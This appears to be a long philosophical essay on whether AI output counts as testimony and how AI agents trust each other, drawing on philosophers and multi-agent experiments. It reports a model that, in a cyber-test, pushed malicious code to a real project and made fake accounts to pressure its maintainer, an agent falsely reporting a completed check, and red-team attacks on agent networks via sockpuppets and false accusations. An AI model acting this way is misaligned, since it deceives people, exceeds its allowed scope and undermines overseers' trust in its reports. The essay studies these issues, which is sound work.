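Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second premise. Sparrow and Flenady explain it by saying that only a being that could feel remorse can be responsible, and that we could never tell real remorse from pretence in something without an expressive face and body. They admit this explanation is controversial, but their argument works with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

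They compare AI output to the squawks of Brandom's parrot, which has learned to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell, because the parrot's squawks are reliably correlated with red things. But the parrot has not described anything, and nobody can ask it to defend a claim. On their view, AI output can justify a belief only if a person vouches for the machine, as a manufacturer or regulator might. That person must then answer for its errors, and "the machine said so" would be an excuse rather than a justification.

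Sparrow and Flenady also write that machine output by itself gives no reason for belief. That seems too strong, since a reliable correlation is a reason, as the parrot shows. They allow that it may be enough if someone with a record of sound judgement has observed that a machine is reliable. Their argument better supports the narrower conclusion that the traveller alone is responsible for relying on the assistant if nobody has vouched for it. In a note they add that ChatGPT can state that red things are not green but cannot stop at a red light. But driverless cars, which they also mention, do stop at red lights, so the argument has to rest on responsibility rather than a lack of practical abilities.

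A forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), gives a different reason for the same conclusion. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, generate text from patterns learned from a vast amount of writing. According to the essay, readers care mainly about the thinking behind a text, and LLM text has none. This is a good reason not to present generated text as one's own. But the lack of thinking matters less to the traveller, who only wants to know where her hotel is.

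### Wider concepts of testimony

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces the view that machines cannot testify to three assumptions about testifiers: that they intend to convey something, that others can judge them as rational and responsible, and that others can trust them in the full sense in which trust can be betrayed. He agrees that AI systems have none of these features. But people still form beliefs from their output, and he says he changed his own views on affirmative action after a conversation with ChatGPT.

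He therefore proposes a separate concept, AI-testimony. On his definition, a person gains knowledge of a proposition by AI-testimony if:

- the system's output states the proposition, or she can infer it from the output;
- an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
- she experiences it much as she would experience the same testimony from a person;
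- the proposition is true.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator's recorded instructions and a phone reading out a text message from its owner's brother. Because no human had thought of the sentence, it includes a chatbot's statement, based on World Health Organization data, that 2,414,347,324 doses of Covid vaccine had been given by 21 June 2021. Freiman assigns responsibility for such statements to the "many hands" behind the system, the people and institutions that build and run it.

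The definition has no condition on reliability or defeaters, so taken literally, it would let someone gain knowledge from a chatbot's lucky guess. It also covers only human listeners, and it is unclear what the third condition would mean for a software agent that reads another agent's message. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also defends AI testimony but sees no need for a category of "quasi-testimony" between people and instruments.

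Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new concepts such as AI-testimony help much. Suppose a student asks several LLMs for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor realises a machine wrote it, but learns something from it about Soviet media. The essay might not count as AI-testimony, because the student selected it, but we still want to know whether the professor may believe what it says.

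Bell would keep the concept of testimony unchanged and model AI systems as if they were human testifiers. He bases this on Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. A conclusion about people carries over to an AI system if the system resembles them in certain respects, if those respects are what make the conclusion true of people, and if no known difference prevents the conclusion from carrying over. For example, someone choosing between two experts who disagree should consider their track records, their biases and what other experts think, because these indicate who is more likely to be right. AI systems have counterparts of these indicators, so the same advice applies when two AI systems disagree.

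The method can also show that a first analogy was too simple. Bell discusses an argument by Amber Ross that people may sometimes defer to an AI system whose workings they cannot follow, just as patients defer to doctors. One condition for deferring to an expert is that the layperson has not done the reasoning herself. A direct translation of this condition would allow deference to an AI system whenever no person or more transparent system had done the task, even if the task were trivially easy and people ought to do it themselves. Bell advises going back to the human case to look for what the translation missed.

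This is a sensible method, but it does not settle whether the default extends to AI. Bell lists differences that might interfere, including that AI systems probably have no beliefs, cannot be sincere and have nothing to lose by being wrong. Most grounds for trusting people by default involve at least one of belief, sincerity and having something to lose. He also accepts that his method is poorly suited to questions that depend on how a system works internally, such as what features an LLM needs for its output to justify a belief.

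### Reading the output like a gauge

Another possibility is to treat the assistant's answer like the reading on a fuel gauge. Philosophers call a belief instrument-based if someone forms it by relying on an instrument's output. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, discusses three accounts of what such a belief needs:

- Keith Lehrer requires the user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy, to have a good basis for this, and to be able to answer objections.
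- Ernest Sosa thinks that people may trust their senses by default but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they build up by using it successfully.
- Alan Millar requires the ability to recognise what the instrument indicates. A driver can see from the gauge that her tank is half full, because the amount of fuel causes the gauge to read as it does.

On Lehrer's and Sosa's accounts, the traveller would need some evidence that the assistant is reliable. The evidence could be modest, such as the assistant having given correct directions yesterday. Reductionists require much the same for human speakers, and Sosa regards language as an instrument that gives us access to other people's minds.

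Freiman rejects the comparison because these accounts assess the instrument and the user's senses but not the content of what a conversational system produces. This objection isn't decisive, since a display that reads "50 degrees" also has content. But a fuel gauge measures one quantity by a known mechanism, whereas an assistant may produce sentences about hotels, medicine and ancient Rome. A hundred correct street directions are poor evidence that it is accurate about medicine. Fricker pointed out that the same problem arises with people, but we have a fair idea of which kinds of human knowledge go together, so we can expect that someone who knows the bus routes can probably also find the station.

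AI systems can fail in less familiar ways. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen argued that many true beliefs people get from AI are not knowledge because they are not safe, meaning roughly that they could too easily have been false. His evidence includes image classifiers that mislabel a picture after changes to its pixels too small for people to see. This evidence is strong for classifiers but weaker for an assistant that gives directions. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

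### Burge on relying on a computer

In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Burge denied that relying on a computer is always like reading an instrument. Begby, in *Cognition through Understanding*, counts the paper among those that apply Burge's distinction between entitlement and justification. The paper's main example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases and used a computer to check them because the calculation was too long for people to survey. Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem only through a kind of experiment, since they depend on evidence that computers are reliable.

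Burge compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving an earlier step may rely on her memory without first testing it, unless something suggests that it has failed. This is because memory is a resource for reasoning, and Burge held that such resources are, "other things equal, to be believed". He thought mathematicians are likewise entitled to accept the printout from Appel and Haken's computer without needing its reliability as a premise, though they would lose that entitlement if they learned that the computer was faulty.

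So Burge's default covers some machines. But Appel and Haken chose the steps their program took, could have carried them out themselves given enough time, and could have explained what it was doing at any point. The developers of a neural network know how they trained it, but usually cannot explain how it gets from a particular question to its answer. It is therefore much harder to see the network as carrying out anyone's reasoning.

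Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having the network write its proof in a formal language and running a simple program to check every step. They then rely on the checker, which works the way Appel and Haken's program did. No similar method can prove where the traveller's hotel is.

### Natural honesty

Reid based trust on a natural tendency to tell the truth, whereas an AI system's tendencies come from its training. A language model first learns to continue human writing, which includes mistakes and lies, and developers then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers. If the ratings reward accuracy, training may produce something like Reid's principle of veracity, but if they reward pleasing answers, it may produce sycophancy, a tendency to say what the user wants to hear. Bell mentions sycophancy as a reason to ask when people may rely on such output. The company that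 runs the assistant can also instruct it, for instance, to recommend hotels that pay a commission.

So this ground applies only if developers have trained the system for honesty and operators have not undone that training. The traveller would not need to know about the training. But training differs between companies and between versions of one model, whereas human nature is roughly the same everywhere. A default based on training would therefore cover only some systems, and she could not easily tell from an answer whether it came from one of them.

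The listener's side of Reid's account applies more easily to AI output. Freiman describes chatbots whose answers appear gradually, as if someone were typing, and whose emojis prompt an emotional response. These features can encourage credulity whether or not the chatbot is accurate.

Sincerity is a further difficulty, because a system without beliefs cannot say what it believes. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) avoids the problem by pairing competence with "audience-orientation" rather than sincerity. Audience-orientation means responding to the situation and needs of the people who depend on the source. It can replace sincerity only if it means responding to users' needs rather than their wishes, because a sycophantic system responds very closely to their wishes.

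### The conditions on language

Coady argued that nobody could interpret a community whose reports never matched the facts. But the assistant writes in English, and people settled what English words mean long before anyone built it. The traveller could understand its sentences even if all of them were false, so being able to understand them gives her no reason to expect them to be true.

Coady could reply that a model's training text must contain many truths about ordinary things, because the people who wrote it learned their words partly from true statements. A model that reproduces common patterns in that text will probably be right that stones are hard. But this gives little support to its answer about where a particular hotel is, since the hotel may have moved after training ended.

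His argument would have more force if software agents developed a signalling code of their own. Engineers could then work out what the signals meant only if the signals matched something in the agents' surroundings often enough. The earlier objection to Coady would still apply, because people can decipher signals that are usually wrong.

### A rational source

Burge took an intelligible statement to be a sign of a rational source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* gives the intermediate step, that speech and writing indicate thought. Whether the argument covers the assistant therefore depends first on whether the assistant has a mind. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT have minds and perform genuine speech acts, and Graham examined their case at the UC Irvine conference. Yunlong Cao argued at the same conference that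 a computer's algorithm already best explains its output, so we need not attribute a mind to it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) concludes that present-day LLMs cannot make assertions.

If Cappelen and Dever are right, Burge's argument applies to the assistant as directly as it does to a Martian. In that case, the argument is also open to Graham's objection that a speaker can reason perfectly well and still lie.

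If they are wrong, Burge could still appeal to the people behind the system, since he allowed that something without beliefs can express a proposition if it is suitably connected to a being with beliefs. Graham quotes Burge's remark that the relation between words and their subject matter "involves a mind", and explains that Burge took an apparent assertion to be a sign of "rational backing". The vaccine chatbot has this backing, because people compiled the figures and chose the rule for reporting them. An LLM's sentence about the traveller's hotel may have none, because although people wrote the training text and designed the system, perhaps nobody has judged that sentence true or checked how the model arrived at it.

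At the UC Irvine conference, Edward Mark proposed a way to restore the backing of a rational source to LLM output. He treats an LLM as a reporter of what some authority would say. On his account, a person is justified in believing the output if the authority is an expert on the subject and has asserted the claim in some utterance, the LLM reliably reports what the authority asserted, and the person justifiably believes that the LLM is a reliable reporter. The last condition, however, gives up default trust in the LLM itself.

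A reader who mistakes an AI-written hotel page for the owner's own words would be entitled to believe it, just as Burge's brain in a vat is entitled to its beliefs. If AI systems are not rational sources, she could lose that entitlement on learning that an AI wrote the page.

### Norms and sanctions

Guilt and other people's disapproval help keep human speakers honest. Bell notes that AI systems are not practically vulnerable to the consequences of their errors and are not proper objects of resentment. Developers may train a system to act as if it had internalised a norm of honesty, but then its reliability comes from the training and not from fear of disapproval.

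Sanctions therefore have to work through people. Freiman quotes Goldberg's observation that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. So this ground depends on whether someone is held responsible for the assistant's errors. If the city's tourist office runs the assistant under its own name and compensates visitors whom the assistant misdirects, the office has much the same reason to make it accurate as it has to train its staff well. Simion could say that the office is party to the social contract even if the assistant, like Lackey's alien, is not. Drivers already rely on traffic lights in this way, because a public authority maintains them and would be held responsible for an accident if both roads had a green light.

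Sanctions are harder to apply when several organisations contribute to an answer. One company may have trained the model, another built the assistant and a third supplied the map. Freiman leaves open how to divide responsibility among them. Sanctions also deter deliberate deception better than they prevent errors that nobody could foresee. Sparrow and Flenady worry that it may be unjust to blame people who could not verify the output. Such penalties may also be ineffective, because a company that can't predict the errors may add a disclaimer instead of making the system more accurate.

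If the traveller cannot find out who runs the assistant, she cannot tell whether anyone would be sanctioned for its mistakes. On Simion's account or Graham's, she might still have an entitlement that depends on facts she does not know. But if no operator is accountable for the system, sanctions can't be what makes it reliable.

### Personal assurance

If machines cannot be responsible for what they say, the assistant cannot give the traveller the kind of assurance that Moran describes. Freiman cites Annette Baier's related view that someone we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Annalisa Coliva argued at the UC Irvine conference that accounts of trust between persons have serious difficulty explaining how anyone could trust AI at all, and offered an alternative inspired by Wittgenstein. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke proposes assessing language models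 for credibility instead of trustworthiness.

A company can vouch for its assistant, but whether that covers a particular answer depends on what the company promises. A manufacturer who guarantees that a thermometer is accurate to within one degree vouches for every reading. A company that describes its assistant as usually right does not vouch for any particular answer, and one that tells users to check important answers expressly declines to vouch for those.

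The traveller could ask the assistant why she should believe it, and it might give good reasons. But if those reasons turned out to be false, she could not hold it to account as Kate could hold Ben, because it gave her no personal assurance. If Lackey is right that the eavesdropper was no worse placed than Kate, the lack of that assurance does not make the traveller's belief less well founded.

### Does reductionism need AI output to be testimony?

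*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* presents its argument as neutral between reductionism and its rival. It describes reductionists as denying that listeners need any principle special to testimony. Such a reductionist can judge the assistant's answer by the same rules as any other evidence. Bayes's theorem, for instance, gives the same result for an assistant, a stranger or a signpost if the traveller enters the same probabilities.

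According to Freiman, Fricker calls recorded announcements "fake testimony" but thinks that a listener who discovers that an announcement is automated need not lose her basis for believing it.

Fricker's own theory would need some changes to cover the assistant, because her definition of trustworthiness requires sincerity, and a system without beliefs could never meet it, however accurate it was. A reductionist could instead ask what best explains the output. The assistant may have looked up a current map, or it may have assembled a plausible address from patterns in old text. Few users know enough about these systems to choose between such explanations, so they would have to rely on track records more than Fricker recommends for human speakers.

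The Positive Reasons principle excludes only reasons that rest on testimony. If AI output is not testimony, the traveller could ask a second assistant whether the first is reliable and count its "yes" as a permitted reason. Reductionists would hardly accept this, since the second answer needs support as much as the first. They should extend the principle to exclude unsupported AI output, whether or not it is testimony.

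Whether AI output counts as testimony matters more to non-reductionists, because their default covers only what someone presents as true. If nobody presents the assistant's answer as true, the default does not apply. A philosopher who lets the traveller believe any stranger by default may therefore still require evidence about the machine. Greco suggested at the UC Irvine conference that different accounts suit different technologies, so some AI systems might be external instruments while others are artificial agents or parts of a group agent. On that view, the tourist office's assistant could count as part of the office, and the traveller might take its directions as the office's testimony. The same directions from an AI system that nobody takes responsibility for would be closer to the typed note on the bench.

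## How AI agents behave as speakers and listeners

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. Agents increasingly work in groups or exchange messages with agents that act for other people. They face a version of the traveller's problem, because they receive many claims that they cannot easily check. Researchers can measure how agents respond to these claims, even if philosophers disagree about whether the claims are testimony.

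A listening agent can go wrong by accepting false claims or by rejecting true ones. It can avoid one of these errors entirely by accepting every claim or rejecting every claim, so we need both error rates to tell whether it judges speakers well. Many experiments measure only how often agents accept false claims.

### Whether agents use a speaker's track record

Local reductionists want listeners to use what they know about the speaker, and a track record is the simplest evidence of that kind. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use track records. They began with two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. Each model had to solve a maths or programming problem after seeing the answers of two peer agents. One peer was always right and the other was always wrong, and the model also saw their answers to five earlier problems. Zhou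 and colleagues trained the models on this task by rewarding correct answers, then reversed the peers' roles so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong.

These models mostly did about as well after the switch as before, whereas a listener that relied on track records would have done much worse. When the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on the maths problems, and it rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on the programming problems. Qwen was judging the two answers and largely ignoring who had given them.

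That worked as long as one of the answers was right. When both peers were wrong and gave only their answers, Qwen solved 5.4% of the maths problems, compared with 64.9% after similar training without peers. When the mistaken peers also showed their reasoning, it solved 48.7%.

The training partly explains what looks like extreme gullibility. One of the two peers was always right during training, so choosing between their answers was a reliable policy. The model kept following it when those conditions changed. On Graham's account, a human listener in that position would keep her entitlement. A model trained on some cases where both peers were mistaken might have relied more on its own reasoning.

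In Epistemic Context Learning, the paper's method, the model first sees only the track record and writes a short profile of each peer. It then receives the new problem and the peers' answers, with the profiles in place of the record. Without further training, this raised Llama's accuracy on the programming problems from 37.8% to 63.5% when the peers gave only their answers. Zhou and colleagues then also rewarded Qwen for naming the reliable peer, and it solved every problem in both test sets when the peers showed their reasoning. So the small models could use a track record, but they rarely did so without interventions like these.

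Larger models were harder to mislead. In the most difficult version of a second experiment, a model had four peers. One was always right, and the other three always gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. When Gemini 3 Pro saw these answers without the peers' track records, it scored 87.8% on exam questions from many subjects, the same as it scored alone. It did not follow the majority, but it gained nothing from the peer that was always right. With track records and profiles, it scored 98.9%.

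GPT-5-mini's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 82.5% alone to 75% with peers but no track records. With track records and profiles, it scored 85%. The set had only 40 questions, so each is worth 2.5 points. The models without profiles also had no track records, so it is unclear whether the larger models needed to write profiles or only to see the records.

A listener that relies on track records has little protection against a speaker who earns a good record and then stops being reliable. When Zhou and colleagues made the reliable peer give wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with profiles fell by more than 40%.

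### How one false answer spreads

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which one agent keeps defending a false answer. They used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 200 multiple-choice questions, half about common sense and half about which software tool suits a request. In a typical group of six, five agents tried to answer correctly, while the sixth had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The agents exchanged messages for ten rounds, and the honest ones had no information about anyone's reliability.

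Abedini and colleagues measured how often an honest agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. They used only questions that all the honest agents got right when no dishonest agent was present, so the dishonest agent was the likely cause of any change. When every message passed through the dishonest agent, honest agents gave up a right answer 65% of the time. The rate was 33% when all six agents could talk to one another, and 24% when every message passed through an honest agent.

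The 65% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because each honest agent in those groups repeatedly heard the same wrong information from one source and nobody else.

A simple equation from research on human groups describes the process well. In each round, an agent's new confidence in an answer is a weighted average of its initial confidence, its current confidence and the confidence of the agents it hears from. Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and an agent starts out certain of the right answer but hears only from a dishonest agent whose confidence in that answer is always zero. Its own confidence is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 after one round and 0.2 + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.44 after two, and eventually settles at one third. If the agent gave no weight to its initial confidence and any weight to the dishonest agent, its confidence would fall to zero.

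Abedini and colleagues fitted this equation to the confidence the agents reported, and it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question. In the equation, every repetition of a claim changes the listener's confidence again. But a tenth repetition by the same man should give the traveller hardly any more reason to believe him. The dishonest agents argued for their answers, though, so some of the change in confidence may have been a response to new arguments.

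Larger groups of honest agents generally resisted better, and so did agents instructed to hold on to their opinions. However, stubborn agents are slower to learn from peers who are right.

### What a warm-up period changes

Abedini and colleagues also gave the listeners evidence about the speakers. Before the main questions, the agents answered ten warm-up questions whose answers the system's owner knew. The owner squared each agent's accuracy to get a trust score and attached that score to the agent's later messages. An agent that was right 80% of the time, for example, scored 0.64. The listeners had instructions to follow high-scoring agents instead of the majority.

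In a harder test, the dishonest agent could identify the warm-up questions and answered them correctly before defending wrong answers. The table shows how often honest agents gave up a right answer.

| Model | No trust scores | Scores, speaker dishonest from the start | Scores, speaker honest during the warm-up | Same speaker, with later spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
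| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The scores helped every model against an agent that was dishonest from the start, but were far worse than no scores when the agent had earned a good one. GPT-OSS-120B, which had been the hardest model to mislead, gave up a right answer 95% of the time with the scores.

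This failure occurred partly because the listeners had been instructed to defer to high scores. But Fricker's point about Russell's chicken also applies, because the listeners did not know that this speaker had answered honestly only to earn the score.

Spot checks on a random fifth of the later questions undid much of the damage, although three of the five models still did worse than they did without scores. Both the warm-up and the spot checks need someone who already knows the right answers, and an agent that meets a stranger on an open network will seldom have such a person to ask.

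### Agents that ask strangers the way

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the traveller's situation and also measures how often agents refuse honest help. Sinha and colleagues placed 250 agents, all running the small model Qwen3-4B, on a simplified map of New York. Of these, 150 were honest agents trying to reach a destination without passing a billboard. The other 100 tried to talk them into routes that went past the billboards. No agent could tell which kind it was talking to. After each run of the simulation, the researchers trained both kinds of agent on the results. The table gives the figures for the honest agents in three versions.

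| | Before training | Generation 8 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest suggestions followed | 6.6% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Honest suggestions followed | 11.8% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Agents that passed a billboard | 76% | 71% | 76% |
| Agents that reached their destination | 46% | 45% | 57% |

The honest agents avoided bad advice mainly by rejecting most advice. Across all versions, they rejected 91% to 94% of dishonest suggestions, but also 83% to 88% of honest ones. They had some ability to tell the two apart. If half of all suggestions were honest, 64% of those that the untrained agents followed would be honest, and 74% of those that generation 8 followed. The corresponding figure for people, from the experiments that Michaelian used, is 54%, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

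Some of these refusals were probably sensible. Sinha and colleagues count a suggestion as helpful if it comes from another honest agent and names a place without a billboard, even if that place is not on the way to the listener's destination.

Despite their caution, between 71% and 82% of the honest agents passed a billboard. Repeated dishonest suggestions seem to be a large part of the reason. An agent that rejects 93% of dishonest suggestions still has about a 52% chance of following at least one if it hears ten. In the simulation, 57% of agents that had one contact with a dishonest agent passed a billboard, compared with 95% of those that had several. About 85% of the agents that first rejected a dishonest suggestion later gave in to manipulation. However, the billboard figures include any visits the agents would have made without bad advice.

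Training helped only a little. Generation 8 was the safest version, but generation 10 reached its destinations most often.

### Friendliness, reputation and agreement

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested whether a friendly relationship makes a model easier to persuade. They paired copies of the same model, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced. In some runs, the speaker and the listener first exchanged a few friendly messages. In others, the listener's instructions described the speaker as, for example, a long-standing colleague. Both approaches made the listener easier to persuade, even though the speaker's arguments were the same and small talk gives a listener very little evidence that the speaker is right.

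The listeners also played a version of the Trust Game and answered a psychological questionnaire about how much they trusted the speaker. Their questionnaire answers had either little correlation with their behaviour or a strong negative one, so asking an agent whom it trusts is a poor way to predict whom it will believe.

Agents on a real network may know much more about one another. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person and running a version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. The agents had weeks of shared history, and each had a reputation based on other agents' votes on its posts.

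In one test, the researchers led an agent to post a false accusation against another agent and nudged a few others to support it. Forty-two agents left 299 comments on the post, and some of them invented details to back it up. One agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The reputation system did not help, because the accusation seemed to come from an agent in good standing.

In another test, three accounts controlled by one person made the same false claim, and each told the agent to check with the other two. Many agents took the agreement as confirmation and did what the accounts asked. A few refused, and one said that agreement among accounts was not a credential. Reid thought agreement between witnesses was powerful evidence if they could not have planned their story together, which the agents that complied had not established.

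The researchers also found that agents sometimes rewrote a request so thoroughly when passing it on that the next agent could not tell where it had come from. A listener in that position would be judging the reliability of the agent that relayed the request rather than that of its original source.

The network also developed some resistance. One agent wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is a small example of the kind of social norm that Graham thinks helps keep testimony reliable, although it made listeners more careful rather than speakers more honest. These are all case studies, so they show what can happen on such a network but not how often.

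### How often the speakers are wrong

Credulity would do little harm if what AI agents said were nearly always true. Zhou and colleagues' scores for models working alone give some idea of how often they make honest mistakes. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 16% of the exam questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 12%. On the science questions, the error rates were 12.5% for GPT-5.2, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 27.5% for the smaller Qwen 3-30B.

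These figures are only a rough guide. GPT-5.2's 12.5% is five mistakes in 40 questions, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 5% to 26%. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The questions are much harder than most of what people ask. An agent that looks up a hotel on a current map should be wrong far less often, but one that relies on old training data might be wrong more often.

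Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini models gained little from the answers of another Gemini model, and they suggest this is because the models share the same knowledge and ways of reasoning. If so, the models probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have learned about a subject independently.

Error rates do not measure how often an agent is wrong when it sounds certain, so a listener cannot use them to judge how often it is overconfident. Agents can be wrong even about their own actions. One agent on Microsoft's network reported that it had completed a verification process, but the system's logs did not support this.

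We can't learn from these experiments how common deception is, because the experimenters decided how many agents would be dishonest. The share was one in six in the typical group that Abedini and colleagues studied, 100 out of 250 in the New York simulation, and three peers out of four in the hardest test by Zhou and colleagues. Microsoft's network was real, but the researchers staged the attacks. The rate of false claims in open use could be very different.

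Whether an agent is too cautious or too trusting depends largely on how many of the suggestions it hears are honest. Suppose an agent from generation 10 of the New York simulation hears 100 suggestions. If 90 are honest, it will follow about 15 of those and one of the dishonest ones, missing 75 pieces of good advice. If only ten are honest, it will follow about two of those and seven dishonest ones. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but it is much too cautious in the first and too trusting in the second, where most of the advice it follows is bad.

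### A speaker that invented its own supporters

The dishonest agents in these experiments were told to mislead others, but a model can also deceive people without being told to. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could break into computer systems. Mythos 5's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access, and its usual safeguards against carrying out cyberattacks were off.

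In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) described that October, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." A maintainer who judged the code by how many people seemed to support it, or by how reasonable they sounded, would have been relying on evidence the model had manufactured.

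Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. CyberScoop reports 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs by two models. Both figures include actions other than lying, so neither is a rate of lying. The task also called for an attack, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a model would deceive someone in ordinary use.

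It is not entirely clear that the model was insincere. An actor who says false things on stage is not lying, and the model may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. In its first report on the incident, AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this with simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

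This makes it harder to judge an agent by questioning it. Fricker wants listeners to work out why a speaker said something, and a person's statements about his aims and principles usually help somewhat with that. A maintainer who asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack would be harmful might have received an honest and correct answer, yet still learned very little about what the model would do next.

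## Writing the two stances as rules for software agents

Anyone who builds a listening agent must decide in advance how it will treat a claim from an unfamiliar source. The two principles about testimony translate fairly directly into rules for this. Let s be a speaker and p a claim, and say that an agent can derive something if it follows from what the agent already believes.

- Default rule: if s says p and the agent cannot derive a defeater, it adds p to its beliefs.
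- Reductionist rule: if s says p, the agent can derive that s is reliable about p, and it cannot derive a defeater, it adds p to its beliefs.

As under the Positive Reasons principle, the agent may not derive s's reliability from anything it knows only from other speakers.

### One stream of messages

Suppose the traveller's assistant is now an agent that exchanges messages with other agents. It has often checked what the railway's agent says about trains and found it right. It knows nothing about agents A and B. Five messages arrive:

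| Message | Default rule | Reductionist rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Railway's agent: the last train leaves at 23:10 | Adds it | Adds it |
| 2. Agent A: the hotel is three blocks from the station | Adds it | Does not add it |
| 3. Railway's agent: the hotel serves breakfast until 11:00 | Adds it | Does not add it |
| 4. Agent B: the last train leaves at 22:00 | Does not add it | Does not add it |
| 5. Agent A: I was guessing about the hotel | Adds it and withdraws message 2 | Does not add it |

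Under the reductionist rule, the assistant ends up with one new belief, which is about the train. It ignores what the railway's agent says about breakfast because the assistant's evidence about that agent covers only trains. Under the default rule, it ends up with three new beliefs, and it gives up the belief about the hotel's location when A supplies an undercutting defeater.

To withdraw message 2, the assistant has to remember that A was the source of the claim. Perrussel, Lorini and Thévenin propose in *From Signed Information to Belief in Multi-Agent Systems* that agents keep track of the source of each piece of information, so that they can justify their current beliefs. These records would also let a reductionist agent check whether its evidence for a speaker's reliability rests on testimony.

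Under the default rule, the order of the messages also matters. If B's message had come first, the assistant would have accepted 22:00 and then rejected the correct time from the railway's agent, because it contradicted something the assistant already believed. Under the reductionist rule, the assistant would have ignored B in either order. A designer can repair the default rule by ranking beliefs, so that a claim accepted only by default cannot defeat one from a source the assistant knows to be reliable.

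Appelt and Konolige, in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, use a ranking of this kind to repair Perrault's early formal version of default trust. In Perrault's version, an agent that believes another agent believes p comes to believe p itself, unless something blocks the step. This lets speakers convince themselves of anything. If A says that the hotel is three blocks away without believing it, A can infer that the assistant now believes it, and so come to believe it too. Appelt and Konolige put the strongest evidence about each agent's state of mind at the lowest level of a hierarchy and the defaults above it. A speaker's earlier lack of belief can then count against adopting the claim, while a listener can still learn from the claim.

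The same loop could arise between software agents if agent B repeats agent A's guess back to A. Source labels would help here too, if the agents pass them on.

Both rules also require the agent to show that it cannot derive a defeater. Appelt and Konolige point out that, for the most popular logics with defaults, no general procedure can determine what an agent should believe. In practice, a program searches for a while and then stops. If it stops too early under the default rule, it may miss a defeater and believe too much. Under the reductionist rule, it may also miss evidence that the speaker is reliable and so believe too little. A designer who expects an agent to be short of time is therefore choosing between these errors.

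### Adding every input

Computer scientists and logicians have studied how to update a set of beliefs since the 1980s. The standard theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. To revise K by a new sentence p, the agent first removes enough of K to make the rest consistent with p and then adds p. The result is K∗p.

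One of the model's basic conditions on revision is the success postulate, which requires p to be in K∗p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls it the most controversial of these conditions, since an agent might reasonably find some statements too implausible to believe, no matter what anyone said.

If the assistant treated every message as an input of this kind, it would add all five. B's message would replace 23:10 with 22:00, because the latest input always takes precedence. This is more credulous than non-reductionism, which lets the assistant reject B's message because of what it already believes.

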